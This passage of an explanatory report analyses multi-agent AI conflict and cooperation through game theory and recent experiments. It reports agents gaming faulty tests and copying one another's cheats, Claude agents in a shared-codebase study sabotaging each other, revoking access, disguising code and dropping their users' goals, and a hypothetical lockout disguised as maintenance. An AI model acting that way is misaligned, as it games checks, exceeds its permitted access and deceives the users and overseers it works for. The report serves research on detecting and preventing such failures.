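Listening more readily to a lone dissenter is risky, because the dissenter may be lying. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Making an agent generally more trusting might therefore improve its performance on hidden profiles but also make it easier to deceive.

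### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how a group can come to share a behaviour that its instructions forbid. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty automated test that correct code failed. They could report the fault or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test.

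In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheating submissions in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
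| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate came largely from a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

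Cheating and names in the naming game spread for different reasons. An agent that cheats does not benefit from matching its teammates, but it learns a working method from their submissions and has reason to think the system tolerates it. Vaid's experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Blocking a cheat may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read it.

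Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

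Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning was much less effective once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

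## Testing whether a system of agents resists conflict

Agents can harm one another even when each is playing a best response. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and in the game of chicken, two players who follow an equilibrium exactly can still reach the worst outcome by chance. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a version of chicken in which both players get 0 if both yield and −10 if both press on. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each player presses on 10% of the time, so they collide in 1% of encounters. Over a hundred encounters, the chance of at least one collision is 63%.

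Here, a system resists conflict if no agent or group of agents can profit by moving it into mutual harm, and no small disturbance can move it there lastingly. A Nash equilibrium is not enough, because it ensures only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the equilibrium itself may be harmful to all the agents.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as the price-fixing sellers did in the earlier example. Conflict in this sense covers any outcome of a mixed-motive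 game that is not Pareto-efficient, including overfishing a lake as well as war.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two countries' rules tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The specialised copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

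The distinction matters because agents that communicate and predict one another better should miscoordinate less often, but they can also collude more easily and do more damage when they conflict. The test below is for conflict. It can miss collusion because it doesn't count losses to people outside the game, such as a cartel's customers.

### A test in six steps

1. Find all the equilibria and judge the system by the worst.
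2. Measure the deviation gains at the strategies the agents actually use.
3. Check whether any group of agents could gain by deviating together.
4. Disturb the system and see whether it returns.
5. Vary the utilities.
6. Add actions that the model left out.

Suppose three agents with different owners use one server. Each day, every agent either shares the server or tries to lock the others out. An agent that tries alone fails and wastes everyone's time. Two agents that try on the same day shut out the third and divide the server between them. If all three try, very little work gets done. The payoffs are jobs completed per day.

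| Other agents that try a lockout | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from trying a lockout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 5 |
| One | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

Everyone sharing is an equilibrium, because an agent that tried a lockout alone would complete 5 jobs instead of 6. Everyone trying a lockout is also an equilibrium, because an agent that went back to sharing would complete none instead of 2. In the only other equilibrium, each agent tries a lockout with probability 11% and completes about 5.4 jobs on average. The worst equilibrium, in which everyone tries a lockout, yields 6 jobs in total when 18 are possible, so the price of anarchy is 3. In larger games, finding every equilibrium may be impractical, in which case the analyst has to search from many starting points and report the worst equilibrium found.

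The agents may not be at any of these equilibria. If each independently tries a lockout on 15% of days, an agent could gain about 0.3 jobs a day by trying every day. If each tries on 5% of days, an agent could gain only 0.03 jobs a day, by never trying. The direction of the best deviation matters as well as the size of the gain, because at 15% the agents have an incentive to make things worse by trying more often.

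The strictest standard for groups is the strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can all benefit by changing their strategies together while the other agents keep theirs. This game has no strong equilibrium, because two agents can abandon sharing to lock out the third and get 7 each instead of 6, and all three would gain by switching from mutual lockout to sharing.

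That standard may be too strict, because it counts plans that the group's own members would abandon. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a weaker one, coalition-proof equilibrium, which has to withstand only those plans that no smaller part of the group would want to break. Sharing is not coalition-proof, because two agents can plan to lock out the third, and either would drop from 7 jobs to 3 by returning to sharing alone. Mutual lockout is coalition-proof, because under any plan to leave it, some of the agents that agreed to share would gain by trying a lockout instead. It is the only coalition-proof equilibrium of this game and also the worst equilibrium.

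Both standards hold the third agent's action fixed. But if that agent fights back, all three end up with 2 jobs each. Two agents that think further ahead may therefore never start a conflict, while two that think only about the next day may start one that neither wanted.

Suppose that all three agents are sharing and that each plays the best response to what the others did the day before. If one agent tries a lockout by mistake, the other two try one the next day, and from the day after that all three do so every day. Returning to sharing would take three simultaneous mistakes. Agents that react more slowly are safer. If each agent judges the others by their last 20 days, one agent has to try a lockout on more than four of those days before the others do the same.

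The payoffs are estimates, so the analyst should also find out how wrong they could be before the conclusion changes. If an agent that tried a lockout alone completed more than 6 jobs, rather than the estimated 5, trying a lockout would be best whatever the others did, and sharing would no longer be an equilibrium. The conclusion could also change if an owner rewards an agent for doing better than its rivals, so that it counts each job they complete as a loss. If that loss is more than a sixth of a job, the agent will try a lockout even when the others are sharing.

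Concern for others prevents mutual harm but also makes an agent easy to push aside. If each agent values another agent's job at more than a fifth of its own, two agents no longer gain by locking out the third, and mutual lockout is no longer an equilibrium. However, a new equilibrium appears in which two agents keep the server and the third gives up, because by fighting back it would gain 2 jobs but make the others lose 10. The third agent's owner may not want it to give up.

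Finally, the table may omit an action the agents can take. If an agent could disguise a lockout as maintenance and complete 8 jobs before the others noticed, the deviation gain from mutual sharing would be 2 instead of 0. A missing action can also make a system look worse than it is. If any agent could ask the owners to divide the server's time, giving everyone 4 jobs whatever the others did, mutual lockout would no longer be an equilibrium, because each agent would gain by asking.

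### Why rational agents may still fight

Fighting normally reduces the total payoff, so there should be an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two agents dispute a resource worth 10. The first would win a fight with probability 60%, and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 2. Their expected payoffs from fighting are 4 and 2, so both would prefer any division that gives the first agent between 4 and 8. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out three reasons why rational states might go to war anyway, and Clifton applies them to AI.

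Private information is one reason agents fight. If each agent believes that it would win with probability 80%, each expects 6 from fighting, and no division of 10 gives both that much. Talking may not help, because a weak agent also benefits from claiming to be strong.

Agents may also fight because they cannot commit to an agreement. Suppose they will divide the resource next month, when the first agent will be strong enough to win with probability 90%. The second agent would then expect a loss from fighting, so it would have to accept almost nothing. It does better by fighting today, which gets it 2 on average. Both would prefer an agreement that gives the second agent 3 next month, but by then the first agent will have no reason to honour it.

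The last reason for conflict is that the agents can't divide the resource. Clifton presents an answer from the political scientist Robert Powell, which is to let a trusted simulation decide the winner. If it gives the whole resource to the first agent with probability 60%, the expected payoffs are 6 and 4, and neither agent bears the cost of a fight. But an agent that loses in the simulation gets nothing, and could still expect at least 2 from a real fight. The simulation therefore works only if both agents can commit to its result, which is again a commitment problem. Clifton considers private information and commitment problems the more plausible causes of conflict.

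Commitments can also cause a fight. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to yield, so each driver has a reason to do it first. If both do it at once, they collide. It isn't clear whether making agents more transparent would help. Close monitoring can reveal a dangerous commitment before an agent completes it, but it can also encourage threats, because an agent has less reason to make a threat that nobody can see.

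The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, lists clashing commitments as a separate cause of conflict. It adds that agents may misread one another's actions and punish a defection that never happened, or that they may not want an agreement and may even want to do harm. Only the last cause requires an agent with bad motives, so the others can lead to conflict even between agents that serve their users faithfully.

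The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes an experiment with agents that used LOLA, a learning rule that accounts for how the opponent learns. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated battle of the sexes they often reached outcomes that were worse for both than an available alternative. This happened because the second game has several reasonable agreements, and separate runs can favour different ones. A system may therefore pass every step of the test with copies of one agent and fail when another developer's agent joins.

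### Three agents and one codebase

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language on a shared machine. None initially knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each of several Claude models.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. They shut down one another's accounts and programs and disguised some of their own code. Each agent was only following its instructions, so the agents had misread one another's intentions in the way the Center on Long-Term Risk warns about.

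Anthropic sorted the endings into four types. An episode ended by force if one agent revoked the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. According to the blog hyrax.dev, a secondary source, 61% of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6 ended by force.

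The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may resort to force sooner.

Some truces also left users with nothing. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing a measure that suited it. The other two lost and abandoned their users' instructions. Much like Powell's simulated fight, the contest settled a dispute over something that couldn't be divided, with little damage, and the losers honoured the result, but the users had not agreed to it. In other truces, the agents cleaned up the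 damage and asked a human to decide, which seems much better when the instructions themselves conflict.

A model limited to permitted actions might have let each agent either install its own version or give way. If repeated overwriting is worse for an agent than giving way, this is a three-player game of chicken, and in each of its pure equilibria one agent installs its version while the other two give way. This model could have predicted passivity and endless overwriting. It could not have predicted the lockouts and disguises, because it would not have included those actions. It also could not have predicted the speed contests, in which agents negotiated over which user's goal to drop.

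The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they could do far more than their task required. An analyst should therefore list the actions the agents' access allows, rather than those their instructions mention. Removing administrator rights would have shortened that list considerably.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers set up both the conflicting tasks and the powerful access, which seldom occur together in normal use. The results therefore show how such a conflict can develop but not how often one will start. The agents were also all Claude models, and three copies of one model may reach a truce more easily than three agents from different developers.

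### Escalation in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested whether language models escalate when they play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation in its 14 appearances.

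| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or an attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

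Payne built accidents into the game that occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected model knew that the action was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen very high levels of escalation on those turns. Gemini's one full nuclear war was deliberate.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it restrained. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

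The games are weaker evidence of whether escalation was a best response, because Payne did not measure what a model would have gained by acting differently. The rules probably created some of the incentive to escalate. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Every game also had a winner, and a game that rewards outlasting the opponent is a poor test of whether models would accept a compromise that benefits both sides.

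*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less use of nuclear weapons when models answered single questions. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The two studies used mostly different models and very different prompts, so repeated interaction may not explain the gap. Still, a model that rarely recommends an attack when asked once may behave differently after an opponent has threatened it for ten turns.

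The answers also varied when the question was repeated. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. An analyst who ran each situation once would have a poor estimate of the model's strategy, and therefore of any gain from deviating.

To check whether their lists of options left anything out, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original list offered only cooperation or refusal. Conditional cooperation sustains agreements in repeated games, so the list had left out a particularly important action.

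### What an agent can guarantee itself

The first steps of the test require assumptions about what the other agents want and how they respond. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, asks instead how much an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. This safety level is

max over sᵢ of min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ may be a mixed strategy. It is the guarantee from two-player zero-sum games, applied to games of any kind. Calculating it requires only the agent's own payoffs.

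The guarantee can be close to the equilibrium payoff. In Tennenholtz's main example, many agents each send a message over one of two lines, and agents on the same line split its value equally. Suppose 100 agents choose between a fast line worth 100 and a slow line worth 50. In equilibrium, about 67 agents use the fast line and 33 use the slow one, and each gets about 1.5.

Now suppose one agent ignores the equilibrium and picks the fast line with probability 1/3 and the slow line with probability 2/3. The worst case for it is an even split of the other agents. The fast line then pays about 2 and the slow line about 1, so the agent averages

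1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3,

which is 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. In general, if the slow line is worth a fraction α of the fast one, an agent that picks the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) can guarantee itself about 4α/(1 + α)² of the equilibrium payoff when there are many agents. This fraction is 8/9 when α is 1/2 and rises to 1 as the lines become equally good. Tennenholtz therefore proves a guarantee of at least 8/9 whenever the slow line is worth at least half as much as the fast one.

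This is attractive for an agent that works among faulty or unpredictable ones, but the guarantee is sometimes weaker. In a type of sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, Tennenholtz finds that a bidder can guarantee itself only about 37% of its equilibrium payoff when there are many bidders.

A good guarantee for each agent also doesn't make the whole system conflict-resistant. In the server game, sharing guarantees nothing, while trying a lockout guarantees 2 jobs. An agent that wants the best guarantee will try a lockout every day, and if all three agents reason this way, they end up in the worst equilibrium. An owner can use the safety level to estimate how much an agent could lose by trusting the others, but not to predict whether the agents will avoid conflict. Tennenholtz still regards Nash equilibrium as the most powerful tool for predicting what agents will do.

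### False assurance

A system can pass all six steps and still end in conflict, and its owners may monitor it less closely because it passed. One reason is that the agents may not be maximising anything. Clifton notes that a system that includes human decision-makers, or one that emerged from evolutionary training, may follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. Hammond and colleagues add that even describing agents as selecting among equilibria is contentious. The dangerous action may also be one that nobody thought to include, as happened in the codebase experiment.

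These are good reasons to distrust a pass, but much weaker reasons to distrust a failure. A single profitable lockout shows that the server's rules reward agents for attacking one another. The analyst would have to rule out every action, every group of agents and every plausible set of payoffs to show that no such opportunity exists.

A failure is also informative when the agents are not fully rational. The three agents might share the server for months out of habit, but if two owners notice that their agents could complete 7 jobs a day instead of 6, they have a reason to rewrite the instructions. Developers may cause the same change unintentionally by training agents on completed jobs. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem, because each one could be serving its owner as intended.

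The objection is therefore strongest against using the test to certify a system. The test is still useful for finding faults before the agents start work, even with a rough payoff table, provided that the analyst tries the suspicious deviations with the real agents. When a system passes, the analyst should list the agents, actions and disturbances that the test covered, so that the system is tested again if someone adds a new tool or another developer's agent.

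## Changing the rules so that cooperation is the equilibrium

When a test shows that agents would gain by harming one another, the system's operators can change the game. They can alter the payoffs, take away actions, let agents make binding commitments, change what the agents know, or give one of them a special role. Some changes remove the gain from a harmful deviation, while others only steer the agents towards a better equilibrium that already existed.

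### Fines and rewards

Suppose someone charges a fine f for each defection in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| With a fine | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − f |
| **Defect** | 5 − f, 0 | 1 − f, 1 − f |

Against a cooperator, defecting with a fine of f yields 5 − f instead of 3, which is worse if f is above 2. Against a defector, it yields 1 − f instead of 0, which is worse if f is above 1. A fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

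A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into a game of chicken, so in both pure equilibria one player exploits the other.

The fine has to be larger if some defections go unnoticed. If a monitor catches a quarter of them, the fine must be above 8. If the monitor also wrongly fines 5% of cooperators, it must be above 10, because only the difference between the two rates discourages defection.

A reward of more than 2 for cooperating has the same effect on incentives as the fine. However, a sponsor has to pay the reward to both players in every round, whereas nobody pays the fine in equilibrium if monitoring is accurate. Fines also require power over the agents, and an owner who dislikes fines may take its agent elsewhere.

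### A reward rule for a chain of models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, use rewards to stop language models from free-riding on a shared task. In their scheme, MAC-SPGG, the models take turns. Each sees either the previous model's output or all the earlier ones, and the last output is the group's answer. An evaluator gives each output a score cᵢ. If C is the score of the final answer and B is the score needed for success, agent i's reward is

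Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)C − P·[C < B] + η cᵢC/B.

The first term is the agent's cost, such as the tokens it uses. The second is its share of the group's return, and the third is a penalty P that applies only if the task fails. The last term is a bonus for the agent's own score, and η sets its size.

The bonus matters most for the earlier agents. If the last agent will produce an excellent answer anyway, an earlier agent doesn't increase its share of the return by improving its draft. With the bonus, each extra point of its own score adds ηC/B to its payoff, so it gains by improving the draft whenever the effort needed for a point lowers its payoff by less than that. Liang and colleagues proved that if ρ, η and P are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds.

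The cooperative result follows partly from the theorem's assumptions. Every output is assumed to have a positive score, on the grounds that language models always produce something, which rules out contributing nothing. The theorem also requires ρ/n to be larger than the cost of any extra point. In an ordinary public goods game, that condition alone would remove the temptation to free-ride.

In the experiments, each model had a separate policy that controlled how it generated text, and the researchers trained these policies on the reward. The mixed chains combined the small models Llama 3.1 8B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Qwen3 8B.

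| Chain | What each model sees | School maths, without → with the scheme | General knowledge, without → with the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | Previous output | 79% → 93% | 72% → 78% |
| Mixed | All earlier outputs | 77% → 96% | 71% → 72% |
| Three Qwen models | Previous output | 77% → 94% | 71% → 78% |
| Three Qwen models | All earlier outputs | 74% → 95% | 68% → 80% |

The gains in maths are less impressive than they look, because Qwen3 8B alone, given a few worked examples, got 92%. The scheme mostly recovered accuracy lost by putting the models in a chain. Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the models. With the smallest model last, it was only 44–56% on general knowledge, even with the scheme. Higher accuracy does not show that the trained models are in equilibrium. That would require checking whether any of them could increase its reward by doing less.

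### Banning actions

A social law bans some actions and lets each agent choose freely among the rest. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) assumes that agents judge an action by its worst possible result. The paper calls a law stable if, whenever the other agent obeys it, all the allowed actions guarantee an agent the same amount and no banned action guarantees more.

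A law that leaves some choice can be more stable than one that prescribes a single action. The table shows one agent's payoffs in a game modelled on Tennenholtz's example. The other agent's payoffs are the same.

| Own action | If the other plays A | If the other plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If the law requires both agents to play A, either can gain by switching to D. If it only bans C and D, neither agent knows whether the other will play A or B. An agent that plays C or D then risks a payoff of 0, while one that obeys is guaranteed 1.

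This depends on the agents being cautious. If a successful C or D gave a payoff of 3 instead of 2, the law would still be stable by Tennenholtz's definition. But an agent that maximizes its average payoff and assigns equal probability to A and B would expect 1.5 from breaking it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a ban on defection is not stable, because an agent that breaks it gets 5 instead of 3. In the previous section's server game, a ban on lockouts is stable against one agent breaking it but not against two agents breaking it together. Tennenholtz also proved that some games have no stable law, and that finding a stable law is NP-complete when the game is given as a payoff table.

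Where no law is stable, the designer has to make the harmful action impossible rather than forbid it, for example by withholding administrator rights like those the agents had in Anthropic's codebase experiment. This works only for actions the designer has thought of.

### Programs that read one another

Cooperation can be an equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma if the players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. Suppose both players submit this one:

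    if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
    otherwise: defect

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, which *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to earlier work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

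Tennenholtz extended the result to any finite game. If a combination of independent mixed strategies gives every player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to, some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. This is like the folk theorem, but the game doesn't have to be repeated. It shares the folk theorem's drawback that cooperation isn't the only equilibrium, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

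The program above is fragile because it compares text. If one player adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Two companies that wrote the program independently would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a more robust program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. Two such programs always cooperate. Their simulations can nest, but each level has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain has 1/ε levels on average.

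Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and the two sustain cooperation under equivalent conditions. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent does best by always cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/3. Tit-for-tat needed a discount factor γ of at least 2/3 in the repeated game, and here 1 − ε takes the place of γ.

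Simulation becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if a program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, the expected number of simulations grows without limit.

A program can also search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds such a proof, up to a certain length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) recounts a theorem by Critch and colleagues that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. This holds even though the problem seems circular, since each copy must first prove that the other will find a proof. DupocBot can also cooperate with programs written differently from itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

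Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more of it under replicator dynamics. They treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, so the same transparency could help a cartel.

Language models are difficult to use in this way. Nobody can yet prove much about what a large model will do from its weights alone. Simulation is more practical, but the simulated copy needs the same prompt, tools and context as the agent that will act. An owner could also show one program and run another, so someone has to verify that the program shown is the one running.

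### Paying for agreement

Side payments can help agents that want to agree but prefer different outcomes, as in the battle of the sexes. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction called TACo in which agents take turns naming the option that is currently best for them. By naming an option, an agent promises to pay each of the others a fixed number of credits if that option wins.

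In one of their examples, two agents choose between two plans, and each promise is to pay one credit. A credit is worth 0.8 to the first agent and 1.2 to the second. The table shows each agent's costs after the payments promised so far.

| Turn | Agent | Cost of plan 1 | Cost of plan 2 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 10 | 4 | Plan 2 |
| 2 | Second | 7 | 7.8 | Plan 1 |
| 3 | First | 9.2 | 4.8 | Plan 2 |
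| 4 | Second | 8.2 | 6.6 | Plan 2 |

The second agent chooses plan 2 on turn 4 and so promises one credit back. From then on the offers repeat, so the auction ends with plan 2, and the first agent owes one credit to the second. Plan 2 also has the lower total original cost, 13 compared with 17 for plan 1. If the offers repeat while the agents still disagree, the auction continues with smaller payments. Im and colleagues proved that the auction always ends after a finite number of turns.

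In a simulation, four aircraft used an auction to choose among 24 possible arrival orders at a shared point. The median auction took 53 turns and the longest took 380. In at least three-quarters of 1,000 trials, the aircraft chose the order with the lowest total cost, and the total was never more than 20.3% above the minimum.

Im and colleagues acknowledge that the auction assumes agents do not plan ahead. In the two-plan example, the second agent can gain by naming plan 1 again on turn 4. The first agent then names plan 2 again and promises another credit. The second agent can now accept plan 2 and end up with two credits, which lowers its final cost from 7.8 to 6.6. Honest bidding is therefore not an equilibrium of the whole auction, even though each honest choice is the best one for that turn.

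### Beliefs instead of messages

The ECON framework for coordinating language models changes what the agents observe. In a typical debate, models read and criticise one another's answers over several rounds. In ECON, a coordinating model suggests a strategy, the other models answer without seeing one another's work, and the coordinator combines their answers (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *From Debate to Equilibrium*).

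Each answering model has a small network that uses past rounds to form a belief about the other models. Based on this belief, the network sets the model's temperature and repetition penalty. Training rewards agreement with the coordinator's final answer, performance on the task, and contribution to the group. The goal is for the models' settings to form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Xie and colleagues report that ECON scored 11.2% higher on average than other multi-model methods on six benchmarks and used 21.4% fewer tokens than a three-round debate. But in Liang and colleagues' comparison, which used small models, ECON scored 89% on school maths and 64% on general knowledge, while Qwen3 8B alone scored 89% and 66% without any worked examples.

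The models in ECON choose only the two settings, so its equilibrium does not rule out that a model could do better with a different argument or answer. Rewarding agreement with the coordinator can also favour a shared mistake. Because one designer sets all the rewards, ECON is a way to coordinate a team rather than to reconcile agents with different owners.

### Steering a community of models

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, apply equilibrium analysis to a community of models that run social media accounts. Each model chooses which groups of people to speak for, by giving each group a weight. The weights add up to one. If wₘ is agent m's list of weights and a is the list of group sizes as shares of the population, the agent's utility is

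uₘ = α(a·wₘ) − κ Σ dᵢⱼ(wₘᵢ + wₘⱼ)² − δ Σ wₘ·wₗ.

The first term rewards a large audience. The second penalizes inconsistency, where the sum runs over pairs of groups and dᵢⱼ measures how differently groups i and j answer questions. The third penalizes resembling the other agents. This utility gives an explicit formula for the equilibrium in which every agent gives some weight to every group.

Suppose there are three agents and two groups, with 80% and 20% of the population. The second term is then constant, because the two weights add up to one. If all three agents speak only for the larger group, an agent that switches to the smaller one loses 0.6α in audience and gains 2δ by being different. With α = 4 and δ = 1, it would lose 2.4 and gain 2, so it doesn't switch, and no agent speaks for the smaller group.

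If the platform raises δ to 2, perhaps by showing users fewer posts that resemble one another, switching becomes worthwhile. In the equilibrium given by the formula, each agent gives the smaller group a weight of 20%. In another equilibrium, two agents speak only for the larger group and one speaks only for the smaller. Wang and colleagues count any equilibrium with a zero weight as exclusion, although both groups are represented in this one.

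Equilibria were calculated for many values of α, κ and δ, using models trained to answer like people with different personality traits. Where an equilibrium with positive weights existed, at least one trait's weight fell below 5% more often for reasoning models, with a rate of 5.0% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 1.1% for the ordinary version. These figures come from the formula, not from agents choosing whom to represent, so they do not show that reasoning leads agents to exclude people.

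Some of the exclusion also comes from the formula itself. An agent that spoke for only one unusual group would be perfectly consistent, but the formula would still penalize it for every difference between that group and the others. In one calculation, this penalty almost eliminated neuroticism, the most common trait, because it differed most from the rest.

### Making one agent responsible

A team can also fail because each member leaves an unpleasant job to the others. Suppose eight agents each value a safe product at 5, and an agent that checks the product's safety loses 1. An agent working alone would always check. In the symmetric equilibrium of the eight-agent game, each agent checks with probability 20%, and nobody checks 16% of the time. The game also has eight pure equilibria. In each, a different agent always checks and the others never do. Naming the checker in advance selects one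 of these equilibria without changing any payoffs.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points below a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

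The table shows how much each change raised the share of cases caught compared with an ordinary team, after adjusting for the model. The last column estimates how much of the improvement came from more testing of the whole system, more discoveries of harm and more attempts to fix it.

| Change | Improvement (percentage points) | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
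| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in a different way, by making the programmers more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on this task but was unreliable overall.

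A second task, building a news recommender, gave similar but weaker results. The lead and the document together brought most models close to the single-agent result, but Opus 4.6 was still 8 points short. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than in the first task.

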